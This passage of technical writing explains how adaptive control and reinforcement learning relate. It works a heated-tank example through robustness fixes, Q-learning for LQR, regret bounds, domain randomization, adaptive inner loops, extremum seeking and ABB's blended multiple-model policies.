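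Projection holds the parameters inside limits chosen in advance. If b̂ must stay between 0.05 and 0.2, the draught can push it no lower than 0.05, and the tank's temperature oscillates but recovers. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use a form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states can all be measured. Of these methods, I would choose this one first for an industrial plant, because engineers usually know that a heater can't cool and roughly how strong it could be. But they have to set the limits beforehand, and a heater that wears below 0.05 falls outside them. Limits on each gain also don't guarantee stability while the gains are changing, as the first Rohrs simulation shows.

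Normalisation divides each correction by a quantity that grows with the signals, such as 1 + x². Without it, the correction becomes 100 times as large when the error and the deviation both increase tenfold. With this divisor, the correction only about doubles when both go from 1 to 10 degrees. But the controller then learns more slowly from large upsets, including those caused by a real change in the plant. Khargonekar and Ortega argued in 1989 that four earlier papers had not proved a lasting robustness margin for normalised controllers. *Reply to 'Comments on the robust stability analysis of adaptive controllers using normalizations'* (1990) defends those proofs as correct.

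Conditional updating lets the estimator learn only when the data are informative. In his reply, Åström stated the principle as "don't fit a model to bad data". Gaudio and colleagues describe a milder version, which caps the covariance P at a fixed maximum. If P can't exceed its starting value, the draught moves b̂ only to about 0.08. Both methods have drawbacks. While conditional updating is withholding updates, the controller is fixed, so a heater that wears out during a quiet month goes unnoticed until the next setpoint change. A low cap on P slows the response to a new heater.

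Adding excitation addresses the cause, but it continuously disturbs the product and wears the actuators. The signal must also be large enough to outweigh the disturbances and slow enough to avoid exciting the unmodelled dynamics. A badly chosen test signal could reproduce the result in the first row of the Rohrs table.

### From zero error to bounded error

These changes also weaken what engineers can prove. The original proof for the tank had dV/dt = −aₘe², which sends the error to zero. Add a disturbance w to the equation for the error, with |w| never above W, and include leakage. The same Lyapunov function then satisfies

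dV/dt ≤ −aₘe²/2 − |b|σ|d|²/2 + W²/(2aₘ) + |b|σ|θ\*|²/2

where d is the vector of gain errors and θ\* the vector of correct gains. The first two terms dominate when the errors are large, so V falls and everything stays bounded. When the errors are small, V may rise again. Averaged over a long time, e² is at most

W²/aₘ² + |b|σ|θ\*|²/aₘ

For the tank with σ = 0.005, the second term alone allows a root-mean-square error of up to 0.28 degrees, even with no disturbance. With the draught, the limit is 0.6 degrees.

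Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the general aim of robust adaptive control as keeping signals bounded and errors proportional to the size of the perturbations. This is harder to guarantee with unmodelled dynamics, because the disturbance they cause depends on the controller's own commands and can grow with them. Many such guarantees hold only if the plant starts close enough to where it should be. A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists guaranteed robustness margins as a separate milestone, well after the modifications of the 1980s.

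### Learning on a live plant

Any controller that learns on a live plant, including one trained by RL, collects its data from the loop it is changing, so good tracking is weak evidence that it is learning the right thing. The drifting tank looked better every hour until it became unstable. Engineers need to record both the gain and the error and set an alarm on each. For a neural policy, they can regularly repeat the input-nudging test on a copy to check whether its responses are growing.

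Steady production is also a poor time to learn. In the tank, data from steady production could not determine two parameters, and a neural policy may have many thousands. Limits on these parameters are harder to set because a single weight, unlike b̂, has no physical meaning. It is more practical to limit the policy's commands, or how far they may depart from those of the last version that engineers tested.

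The fallback controller matters most when learning goes wrong quickly. Adams could have disengaged the MH-96, but he was handling a spin, failed instruments and an unfamiliar display mode. A fallback that depends on an operator noticing the problem may fail in the same way. An automatic fallback needs a trigger that doesn't rely on the reading the controller is learning from. In the tank with the faulty thermometer, that reading looked normal for ten hours.

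## How reinforcement learning and adaptive control are related

An RL controller that learns on a live plant runs into the same problems as an adaptive controller. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) argued that it is an adaptive controller. They wrote for control engineers and used control terms to describe RL, which has roots in the study of animal learning.

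### What the three adjectives mean

"Direct" means, as in adaptive control, that the method finds a control rule without first building a model of the plant. "Adaptive" means that the controller improves from data, because nobody has an accurate model to design from. "Optimal" means that the objective is to minimize a total cost rather than follow a reference.

Most adaptive control follows a reference. In these regulation and tracking problems, someone has already decided what the plant should do, whereas in an optimization problem, working that out is part of the task. The main concern in regulation and tracking is whether the loop is stable. Sutton and colleagues point out that process control usually starts from overall objectives, such as maximizing yield or minimizing energy use, and that engineers generally can't meet these by planning a trajectory and then tracking it.

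The heated tank shows the difference. When its heater became 30 percent stronger, the self-tuning regulator was designed to restore the old response, a pole of 0.1, which takes a feedback gain of 6.15. But the original gain of 8 came from minimizing a penalty of x² + u²/728 each minute, and for the stronger heater that penalty is lowest at a gain of 6.43. A given heater adjustment now has more effect for the same penalty, so the gain that minimizes the penalty corrects deviations slightly faster than before.

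With a heater worn to half its output, restoring the old response takes a gain of 16, whereas the penalty is lowest at 12.7. In this case, the penalty is only about 4 percent higher at a gain of 16. The increase comes from driving the worn heater harder to restore the old response.

### Two routes to the same gain

Control engineers call this problem (a linear plant with a quadratic penalty) the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. Despite the name, it is an optimization problem. Write ρ for the weight on the heater command, 1/728 or about 0.00137, and let px² be the total future penalty from a deviation of x under the best policy. The total must equal this minute's penalty plus the total from wherever the tank goes next:

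px² = minimum over u of [x² + ρu² + p(ax + bu)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Kx, with K = abp / (ρ + b²p). Substituting this back gives the Riccati equation:

p = 1 + a²p − (abp)² / (ρ + b²p)

For the original tank, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the solution is p = 1.099, and K is 8. An indirect method estimates a and b from data and then solves this equation.

Q-learning, the method that Sutton and colleagues use as their main example, estimates something else. Q(x, u) is the total penalty from applying the command u once and following a given policy afterwards. For a linear plant it is a quadratic with three unknown numbers:

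Q(x, u) = h₁₁x² + 2h₁₂xu + h₂₂u²

For any x, the command −(h₁₂/h₂₂)x minimizes Q, so the improved gain is h₁₂/h₂₂. On the original tank, h₁₂ is 0.0989 and h₂₂ is 0.01236, which gives a gain of 8.

The controller can fit all three numbers without knowing a or b, because Q has to satisfy

Q(x(k), u(k)) = x(k)² + ρu(k)² + Q(x(k+1), −Kx(k+1))

The h's are the only unknowns here, since everything else is a reading, a command or a known weight. Each minute gives one linear equation in the h's, and recursive least squares, the estimator used in the self-tuning regulator, can solve these equations.

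The tank now has the 30 percent stronger heater, but the policy is still u = −8x. On three occasions when the tank is one degree too warm, the controller tries a different command, then returns to the policy.

| Command | Deviation a minute later | Penalty in that minute | Total penalty, with u = −8x afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −0.14 | 1.0879 | 1.1097 |
| −7 | −0.01 | 1.0673 | 1.0674 |
| −6 | 0.12 | 1.0495 | 1.0654 |

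The first row gives the total for the policy itself. The total starting from a deviation of −0.14 is 0.14² times the total starting from one degree, so the total from one degree is 1.0879/(1 − 0.0196), or 1.1097. Each of the other totals adds 1.1097 times the square of the next deviation. A parabola through the three totals is lowest at a command of −6.45, so the new gain is 6.45. Repeating the procedure with that gain gives 6.43, the best value for this heater.

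The indirect method can use the same readings. The first two rows show that a − 8b = −0.14 and a − 7b = −0.01, so b is 0.13 and a is 0.9, and the Riccati equation gives 6.43 at once. It needs two readings instead of three, and no second round. (With noise, both methods need many more.)

If the controller only ever applies u = −8x, the indirect method can determine only a − 8b, not a and b separately, and the direct method has only the first row to work with. Q-learning's three numbers contain a model even though the method never writes one down. For example, h₂₂ = ρ + b²p, so anyone who knows ρ and p can calculate the magnitude of b. Q-learning therefore needs data as informative as the indirect method does.

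Bradtke described this method in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation* and tested it on a simulated flexible beam with 20 state variables and one actuator. The Q-function for this beam has 231 unknown parameters. The method used 500 time steps per policy update, and after eight updates it had nearly reached the optimal controller. Without noise, 21 steps would have been enough to identify a model of the beam, because each step gives 20 equations for the model but only one for the Q-function.

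Bradtke, Ydstie and Barto (1994) proved in *Adaptive linear quadratic control using policy iteration* that the policy iteration method converges to the optimal controller. They describe this as the first convergence result for this family of RL algorithms on a continuous problem. Their proof relies on persistent excitation, which adaptive controllers also need to learn their parameters. The method must also start from a gain that already stabilizes the plant.

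Another version tries to learn the best policy's Q-function directly, without evaluating other policies first. Bradtke found that this version can settle on a false solution whose gain makes the plant unstable. The tank's Riccati equation also has a false solution, p = −0.125, and the corresponding policy, u = 91x, multiplies any deviation by ten every minute. Since a total penalty can't be negative, a check on the sign of p would reject this solution, but someone has to add that check.

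### Two vocabularies

*From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) traces RL to Richard Bellman's approach to adaptive control. Bellman added the probabilities of the unknown parameters to the plant's state, then looked for the best policy on this larger state. This approach is called dual control, and the approximations researchers developed to make it computable eventually became modern RL.

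Since then each field has developed its own terms, and many of them match closely.

| Adaptive control | Reinforcement learning | What they have in common | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent excitation | Exploration | The commands must vary enough to reveal what the controller doesn't know | Excitation is a property of the data, exploration a way of acting |
| Certainty equivalence | Model-based RL | Fit a model, then choose actions with it | Certainty equivalence treats the model as exact, while some model-based RL allows for its errors |
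| Dual control | Bayes-adaptive RL | Weigh what an action would reveal against its immediate cost | Mainly the name |
| Adaptive critic | Actor-critic | One part estimates long-term cost and another adjusts the policy | Control engineers put more weight on proving stability |
| Extremum seeking | Policy gradient | Move the parameters in whichever direction improves measured performance | Policy gradients are more general |

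The term "model-based" can cause confusion. Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement learning for control*, note that AI researchers use "model-based RL" for methods that learn a model from data, which control engineers would call system identification. To an engineer, a model-based controller may also be one that was given its model at the start. Anyone buying a "model-based" learned controller should ask whether it learns its model, because only a controller that does can update the model when the plant changes.

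### The cost of learning while controlling

A controller that learns while running a plant makes worse decisions than one that already knows the plant. Researchers measure the difference as regret, which is the total penalty over T steps minus T times the best policy's long-run average penalty. If random disturbances move the tank by about 0.1 degrees each minute, the best policy's average penalty is 0.011 per minute.

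Part of the regret comes from using the wrong gain. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that this part grows with the square of the error in the estimated model when the error is small, so a nearly correct model is almost as good as an exact one. On the original tank, a gain of 9 instead of 8 raises the average penalty by 1.1 percent, and a gain of 10 raises it by 4.5 percent.

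The rest comes from probing. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the penalty that probing adds. On the tank, random extra commands with variance s² add h₂₂s² to the penalty each minute, where h₂₂ is the same number that appears in the Q-function. Probing with a standard deviation of one unit adds 0.012, which more than doubles the best policy's average penalty.

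More probing gives better estimates but adds a larger penalty of its own. Leaving out constants, the squared error in the model after T steps is about 1/(s²T). The penalty from using the wrong gain therefore adds up to about 1/s² over the whole period, while the penalty from probing adds up to s²T. Their sum is smallest when s² = 1/√T, which makes the regret, or total extra penalty, proportional to √T. Over a period four times as long, the regret doubles, so the average extra penalty per minute halves.

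Simple certainty equivalence performs well when the controller adds random probing that fades over time, because its performance loss is proportional to the square of the model error. An earlier analysis of a more cautious controller, whose loss was proportional to the error itself, gave a faster-growing regret of order T^(2/3). But Mania and colleagues stress that the cautious design tolerates much larger errors before the plant becomes unstable. Just after a major overhaul, this tolerance may matter more than how fast regret grows in the long run.

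Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that, in the worst case, no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than √T. They did this by showing that following the best policy doesn't provide the information needed to confirm that it is the best. For example, a second tank with a = 0.5 and b = 0.05 gives exactly the same temperature readings as the original under u = −8x, because its deviation also shrinks to a tenth each minute. Yet its best gain is 6.65. A controller can tell the two tanks apart only by departing from u = −8x, which makes control worse if the tank is the original one.

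The exceptions are useful in practice. According to *Controller Identifiability* (2026), the data only have to reveal the best gain, which they can do without revealing the whole model. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) works through a one-state plant with no penalty on the command. On the tank, the best gain would then be a/b, which is 9. Using that gain produces readings that show a − 9b = 0, which is exactly the information the controller needs. After a short period of probing, the controller's regret grows only with the square of log T. Knowing b in advance helps in a similar way, so an engineer who can measure the heater's strength separately may need far less probing.

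These results are weaker than they seem for a plant that changes, because they assume a linear plant with constant parameters and a state that the controller can measure in full. If the variance of the probing signal falls in proportion to 1/√T, it is about 1/700 of its initial value after a year of one-minute steps, so the controller has nearly stopped probing by the time contractors replace the heater. Fisher and Annaswamy (2025) add in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* that earlier methods of this kind rely on accurate parameter estimates for stability, and so can't safely discard much old data. They leave plants that vary over time to future work.

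### Where the fields part

According to *Integration of adaptive control and reinforcement learning for real-time control and learning* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021), adaptive control can provably enforce objectives such as regulation and tracking in real time, but can't directly guarantee the best long-term performance. RL handles a much broader range of objectives by learning offline in a simulator, but the resulting policies often do badly on real plants because the simulator was wrong. The Darmstadt heating network fits this description well. In the abstract of a lecture, *Adaptive Control and Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, Anuradha Annaswamy, an adaptive control researcher at MIT, also stresses the similarities between the two fields, which both mostly adjust a policy's parameters by steps resembling gradient descent.

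Researchers closer to machine learning distinguish the two fields differently. Matni and colleagues argue that self-tuning regulators and modern RL appear to have the same objective, and that the fields differ mainly in what their researchers prove. In classical adaptive control, they prove that a controller eventually reaches the right behaviour. In learning theory, they try to determine how good the controller is after a given amount of data, which a plant manager would want to know. In a tutorial listed by INFORMS, the operations research society, the machine-learning researchers Claire Vernade and Onno Eberhard trace both fields to dynamic programming and say they still differ in methods, goals and culture after decades of influencing each other.

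These accounts are compatible, but they differ on which shortcoming is serious. Annaswamy's concern seems more urgent for a plant that can be damaged, because a controller that performs well on average can still perform badly for an hour. Buşoniu and colleagues similarly say that AI researchers focus on performance under a reward they are free to choose, while control engineers start from stability.

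RL often discounts future penalties, so a finite total penalty does not prove that the loop is stable. For example, suppose a tank's swings grow by 5 percent every minute and the penalty is the square of their size. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, the total penalty is still finite because 0.9 × 1.05² is just below 1.

Changing the policy during operation can make the system unstable even if each gain would be stable when held fixed, as in the first Rohrs simulation. (This requires at least two state variables, so it cannot affect the tank.) To avoid this instability, methods that update the gain at every step, such as those that Bhole and colleagues study, make only small changes each time. The algorithm by Vignola and colleagues has a cruder safeguard. It returns permanently to its initial stabilizing controller if the state grows too large or the estimated model gives an unreasonable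 gain.

Fisher and Annaswamy keep stability separate from learning. Their design uses a model reference adaptive controller to stabilize the plant without probing, and uses probing only to find the best gain. Operators could switch off probing during a delicate production run and keep the stability guarantee. In simulations where the initial gains did not stabilize the plant, this controller stabilized it quickly, while methods that had to learn a model first incurred large penalties. The guarantee holds only if engineers know bounds on the unknown parameters and the uncertainty enters the plant in a way that the commands can cancel.

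RL can work with much weaker assumptions about the plant's form than adaptive control, but usually needs more data. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) compares an indirect method with a direct one that perturbs the gain and measures the cost. Halving the remaining excess cost takes about 4 times as much data with the indirect method and 64 times as much with the direct one, largely because the direct method can't reuse old data. However, the direct method needs no separate excitation condition and no initial batch of data. Some other direct methods, described by Bhole and colleagues, do reuse old data by computing each update from statistics of everything recorded so far.

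In 1991, Sutton and colleagues recommended direct methods, which learn a controller without a model of the plant, mainly because these methods required less computation. They expected this saving to matter little for linear regulation, where designing a controller from a model is easy, and a great deal for nonlinear optimal control. Computers have since become much faster, but plants still generate data only in real time. This weakens the original case for direct methods on slow processes.

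### Frozen policies and policies with memory

An RL-trained policy is no longer adaptive in the control engineer's sense once engineers freeze it. The policy u = −8x, for example, applies the same gain to the old heater and the new one, no matter how many readings show that the heater has changed.

If the controller was trained in a simulator, "direct" is also a poor description, because someone first had to build a model of the plant. Of the three adjectives, only "optimal" still applies, and it refers to the simulated plant. The argument of Sutton and colleagues applies to a controller that is still learning. The controller for the cooling plants was adaptive in this sense because its prediction model was retrained every day, although it was closer to an indirect method than a direct one.

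A frozen policy can still adapt if it has memory. Suppose that the tank's controller stores the previous reading and command, and that a is known to be 0.9. It can then use this fixed rule:

b̂ = [x(k) − 0.9x(k−1)] / u(k−1)

u(k) = −0.8x(k) / b̂

With the original heater, b̂ is 0.1 and the gain is 8. After the heater becomes 30 percent stronger, a tank that is one degree too warm gets a command of −8 and ends up 0.14 degrees too cold. After this one step, b̂ is 0.13 and the next command uses a gain of 6.15. The gain changes because the contents of the memory have changed, while the numbers in the rule stay the same.

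A recurrent neural network, which passes an internal memory from each step to the next, can learn to do something similar without anyone programming the estimation. If it trains on many tanks with different heaters, it earns more reward when its memory captures which tank it is running, so training favours networks that work this out from recent readings. Engineers call this implicit identification. Training on only one tank doesn't encourage it, because identifying the tank earns no extra reward.

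This fits Bellman's formulation. For a plant with known parameters, the best policy needs only the present state. If the parameters are unknown, it also needs the history of readings and commands, and Matni and colleagues define policies as functions of that whole history. Bellman's larger state summarizes the history as a set of probabilities, and the best policy is a fixed rule that acts on that state. In this sense, a perfect dual controller is also a frozen policy, and a self-tuning regulator is a fixed program with â, b̂ and P in its memory.

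In practice, the two differ because engineers write the regulator's update law and can state the conditions under which it works, while a network learns its estimation rule in training. The network may cope with effects that no simple update law covers, such as a sticking valve, if the simulator included them. But there is usually no proof of what it will do outside the range of plants it trained on. In process control, according to the survey by Bloor and colleagues, McClement and colleagues trained an agent offline on a wide variety of simulated processes so that it could quickly tune controllers for processes it had not met before. How well the agent would tune a real plant's controller depends on whether that plant resembles any of the simulated ones.

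Memory doesn't remove the need for excitation either. When the tank sits at its setpoint, u(k−1) is close to zero and the two-line rule divides one noisy number by another. A trained network would probably average many readings and change its gain more gradually, but it can't extract information that the readings don't contain.

Memory alone also doesn't make a policy adaptive, since a network may use it only to smooth noise or compensate for a delay. Engineers can test for adaptation in a simulator by changing the heater's strength, letting the frozen policy run for a while, and measuring how strongly it responds to a one-degree deviation. If the response is the same as before, the policy hasn't adapted to the new heater.

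## Choosing how a learned controller will cope with change

Engineers have six main ways to keep a learned controller working as its plant and sensors change. The methods differ in how much of the controller adjusts during operation, from nothing to every parameter of a neural network. A controller that can adjust more copes with more unforeseen changes, but engineers can test less of its behaviour in advance.

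### A frozen policy trained on many plants

Domain randomization prepares a policy for change in advance, so the policy can stay fixed in service. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for properties such as mass, friction, actuator strength, sensor noise and delay. RL trains one policy to score well on average across all these simulated plants. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), the policy should then work on a real plant whose dynamics lie within the training range.

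Suppose training covers three equally likely heaters for the example tank, with 0.5, 1 and 2.5 times the original strength. The old gain of 8 is unstable with the strongest heater. The gain with the lowest average penalty is about 5.1, which is stable with all three and gives poles of 0.65, 0.39 and −0.37 respectively.

This tolerance worsens control of the original tank. A deviation now shrinks to 39 percent of its value each minute instead of 10 percent, and the total penalty rises by 11 percent. With the worn heater, the penalty is over a fifth higher than under the old policy, because the gain must stay low enough for the strongest heater.

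The theory is clearest for linear plants like this one. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives a way to search for such a gain while keeping the loop stable at every step, but leaves plants that vary over time to future work. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), Fujinami, Lee and colleagues proved that, with a suitable training range, the controller's excess cost eventually falls at the best possible rate as data increases, the same rate as certainty equivalence. With little data, they found that robust control does better, because it can stabilize a plant using only rough estimates. Designing the tank's controller for the worst of the three heaters gives a gain of 6.

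Engineers have less theory to rely on when a plant is nonlinear and its commands are continuous. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that the known limits on how much performance a randomized policy loses outside its simulator all seem to require a finite set of actions.

*GzDRL* (2026) compared policies that balance a pendulum on a simulated drone. Over 1,000 episodes with varied parameters, the policy trained on a single drone scored 440 on average. The policy trained with mass, inertia and motor response randomized by up to 10 percent scored 643. If the test varied the parameters only within that same range, it was an easy test for the randomized policy.

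Results on hardware are less favorable. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, used a test bench that imitates a car's powertrain, including backlash, the free play between its parts. They compared three controllers: a policy trained with domain randomization, a conventional controller designed from a nominal model, and a combination in which a frozen policy adds a limited correction to the conventional controller's command. Training varied six physical parameters by up to 50 percent. The table shows tracking error, so lower is better.

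| Test | Randomized policy alone | Conventional controller alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, random parameters | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Simulation, extreme parameters | 1.48 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| Bench, 5 mm backlash | 0.400 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| Bench, 7.5 mm backlash | 0.546 | 0.369 | 0.361 |

On the bench, the randomized policy had about 50 percent more error than the conventional controller. Combining the two gave the lowest error, but it was only 11 percent lower than the conventional controller's in one test and 2 percent lower in the other, which used more backlash and a different reference signal. Both baselines were fairly weak, because the conventional design ignored backlash and the standalone policy had the same small network and 500 training episodes as the policy that only had to learn a correction. Yonezawa and colleagues also suspect that they randomized too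 widely.

Limiting the learned correction makes its effect easier to bound. If the original tank keeps u = −8y and a policy can add or subtract at most one unit of heat, the policy can shift the settled temperature by at most 0.11 degrees. Yonezawa and colleagues prove a general version of this, but they assume that the mismatch between the model and the plant is also bounded. With a heater 2.5 times as strong, the mismatch grows with the command. The conventional loop is then unstable by itself, and a one-unit correction can't prevent large swings.

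Randomization can't teach a policy to infer what its readings don't reveal. Engineers might add a random offset of up to two degrees either way to a thermometer's readings during training, but a policy with only that thermometer still can't tell what the offset is. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises engineers to measure the plant's important properties first and randomize what remains uncertain. They should then test the policy on parameters, sensor conditions and delays left out of training.

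### A policy that infers conditions from recent readings

Engineers can also train a policy with memory on a range of plants. Because it receives past readings and commands, it can change its gain while its parameters stay frozen, instead of using one compromise gain for every plant.

Bloor and colleagues describe two applications in process control. In one, Ma and colleagues added historical data to a policy's inputs to cope with delays in a polymerization process. In the other, Byun and colleagues trained batch-process policies that control the plant and also probe it to identify its parameters, as a dual controller would.

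Annaswamy and colleagues compared controllers in a simulation of a drone that had ten seconds to land on a moving platform. They varied the drone's mass, dimensions and inertia by up to 25 percent. A policy trained only on the nominal drone landed in 48 percent of trials, and a domain-randomized policy in 75 percent. A meta-learning controller, in which a previously trained network updates the policy during operation, landed in 88 percent. It also took 3.4 seconds on average, compared with 7.1 for the randomized policy. But the meta-learning controller had been trained on the same variations used in the test.

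Outside the training range, the policy's behaviour depends on how its network extrapolates. Suppose the tank's network was trained on heaters up to 2.5 times as strong as the original and is then used with one four times as strong. If it applied the gain for the strongest heater in its training, 3.2, the loop would be stable, with a pole at −0.38, but nothing in its training guarantees that it will apply that gain.

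The controller in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* also adjusts how it infers the plant's state, at a limited rate. It measures how improbable each new reading is under its current model, and improbable readings make it update the model and keep its MPC further from the limits. The safety result assumes that estimation errors stay bounded during adaptation, which engineers would struggle to check after an unknown sensor change. The update steps must also shrink over time, so in its fifth year of use the controller would probably adapt more slowly to a rebuilt plant than in its first. The evidence comes only from simulation.

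### An adaptive loop beneath the policy

Annaswamy and colleagues keep RL and adaptation in separate loops. They first train a policy in a simulator of the nominal plant. In service, the simulated plant runs alongside the real one, and the policy's commands depend on the simulated state:

dxᵣ/dt = Axᵣ + B[uᵣ + g(xᵣ)], with uᵣ = π(xᵣ)

The real plant has changed to

dx/dt = Ax + B[Λu + g′(x)]

where Λ represents the remaining strength of the actuators, and g and g′ are the old and new nonlinear effects. The inner loop starts from the policy's command and adds a correction for the gap between the real and simulated states, e = x − xᵣ. It then applies adjustable parameters that compensate for the changes in Λ and g. An update law driven by e adjusts those parameters.

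Suppose the tank is one degree too warm and its heater has worn to half strength. The policy outputs −8 units, which brings the simulated tank to within 0.1 degrees of its target but the real one only to within 0.5. The inner loop responds to this 0.4-degree gap by amplifying the policy's output. Once it has learned to double that output, −8 becomes a command of −16, and the real tank follows the simulated one.

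The stability theorem says that, from any starting state, all signals stay bounded and e goes to zero. It makes several assumptions:

- The policy keeps the simulated plant's state bounded.
- Engineers know A and B and can measure every state.
- The changes affect the plant only through the channels that the commands use.
- The nonlinear effects are weighted sums of known functions, with unknown but constant weights.
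- Λ is symmetric and positive definite, with a size of at most 1, so actuators may weaken but not fail completely or reverse.

The last condition excludes a stronger heater, although engineers could rescale the model to the greatest heater strength they consider plausible. The theorem doesn't cover a late reading or an offset thermometer. If commands are limited, the guarantee for every starting state holds only when the plant is stable without control, as the tank is.

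The inner loop restores the nominal plant's behaviour, which may no longer be optimal. Annaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the design of a better target to future research. For the tank's worn heater, the resulting loss is small, about 4 percent of the penalty, as with the self-tuning regulator.

In the landing test with parameters off by up to 25 percent, this controller landed successfully in 82 percent of trials, slightly less often than the meta-learning controller. Annaswamy and colleagues then simulated a sudden loss of thrust in one propeller, a failure the meta-learning controller had not been trained on. The table gives the percentage of successful landings.

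| Thrust lost | Nominal policy alone | Meta-learning | Policy with adaptive inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| 10% | 74 | 78 | 88 |
| 25% | 34 | 41 | 73 |
| 50% | 14 | 8 | 54 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 27 |

The adaptive loop copes much better with this fault, though it still fails almost half the time when the propeller loses half its thrust. A proof of eventual convergence doesn't guarantee a landing within ten seconds. The comparison also leaves out the domain-randomized policy and measurement noise, and a meta-learning controller trained on damaged propellers would be a stronger baseline.

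With the 25 percent parameter variations, the combined controller's average cost was 40 percent higher than the best achievable without those variations. Adaptive control alone had an average cost 115 percent higher, partly because it could land from fewer starting positions.

### Handing over to extremum seeking

Extremum seeking improves a measured score by trial and error, without a model of the plant. It makes each command oscillate and uses the score to decide which way the command should drift. Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker (2026), in *Planning for Change*, combine it with a frozen policy. Their version sets command i to

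uᵢ = √(αωᵢ) cos(ωᵢt + kJ)

where J is the measured penalty, ωᵢ is a different frequency for each command, and α and k are tuning constants. While J is rising, the cosine moves through its cycle faster, so the harmful movement ends sooner. While J is falling, the helpful movement lasts longer. Over many cycles the plant drifts towards a lower penalty. This works even if engineers don't know the sign of the plant's response, so a reversed valve doesn't defeat it as it would an ordinary adaptive law.

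In the simulations, a robot arm has to push a block to a target. The frozen policy brings the arm to the block, and extremum seeking takes over on contact. The policy had trained with a friction coefficient of 1.0, but the test table had patches with coefficients of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The policy alone lost contact with the block on the roughest patch. Extremum seeking alone found no useful direction to push and sent the block off the table, while the combination got the block to the target. These are example runs without success rates, so it isn't clear how reliable the combination is. The convergence proof assumes bounded friction, a target with limited speed, and fast enough oscillations.

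*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated particle accelerator with 22 adjustable magnets. The controller switches to extremum seeking when the beam looks unlike the training data. Saxena and Scheinker show that moving a magnet produces a recognizable change, but don't report how well the combined controller then tunes the beam.

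Extremum seeking slows down as the number of tuned parameters grows and can get stuck at a local optimum, as Saxena, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems*. In a process plant, its constant oscillation would also wear valves and disturb the product. The method may suit occasional tuning of a few setpoints better than direct control of a slow tank.

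### ABB's blend of policies

Rastegarpour, Feyzmahdavian and Isaksson, researchers at the automation company ABB, combined RL with multiple-model adaptive control in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Robustness via Integrated Multiple-Model Adaptive Control* (2024). They built several approximate models of a plant and trained a policy for each. During operation, every model predicts the next reading. The controller multiplies each model's probability by exp(−λe²), where e is that model's prediction error, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It then averages the policies' commands, weighted by these probabilities. It keeps each probability above a minimum so that a rejected model can return later.

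This example uses the same four tank models as the earlier multiple-model example (b at 0.05, 0.1, 0.13 and 0.2), again with the 30 percent stronger heater. The models start with equal probabilities, and λ = 10. After the first command of 9 units, the correct model has a probability of 66 percent and the original one 32 percent. The blended feedback gain is then 6.75, already close to the correct 6.15.

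ABB tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor for ten days, with a change of product grade on day 5. After that change, a policy trained on a single model broke the product density limits badly. A version of the method that needs less computation, and trains one policy on blended observations, also broke them badly. Blending the commands of separate policies was more reliable.

The conventional controllers in the comparison made more profit but had trouble staying within the limits. Two of the three were weak baselines because they used incorrect models of the reaction. The third had a perfect model and met the limits in about 98 percent of conditions. Blending policies therefore looks better than relying on one incorrect model, but the test doesn't show that it beats well-maintained conventional control.

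The accompanying proof covers fewer cases than the method. It assumes that all the models respond identically to commands, which excludes a heater of unknown strength. If that response is nonlinear, the proof shows only that the next state is no higher than a safe value, so it doesn't guarantee that the state stays above a lower limit.

### RL above a simple controller

RL can also choose the gains or the setpoint of an ordinary controller. Engineers can then analyse the fast feedback loop and restrict RL to settings they have checked. For the tank, every fixed gain from 2 to 4.5 is stable with a heater up to twice the original strength, even if readings arrive a minute late. RL could choose gains in that range without engineers having to analyse its network. It should change the gain only occasionally, because rapid switching can destabilize a loop with a delay.

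This safety margin makes control slower. At a gain of 4.5, the original tank's pole is 0.45 instead of 0.1. RL also can't correct a fast fault if it adjusts the gain only once a day.

An outer policy can correct a sensor offset if it has an independent measurement. If the tank's controller has integral action and its thermometer reads two degrees high, the controller will keep the tank two degrees too cold. A policy that learns from laboratory samples can raise the setpoint by two degrees. After a technician recalibrates the thermometer, the tank will be two degrees too hot until the policy or an operator lowers the setpoint.

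RL can instead keep the model inside a conventional controller up to date. Bloor and colleagues describe work by Zhang and Li in which RL updates an MPC's model as a catalyst loses activity.

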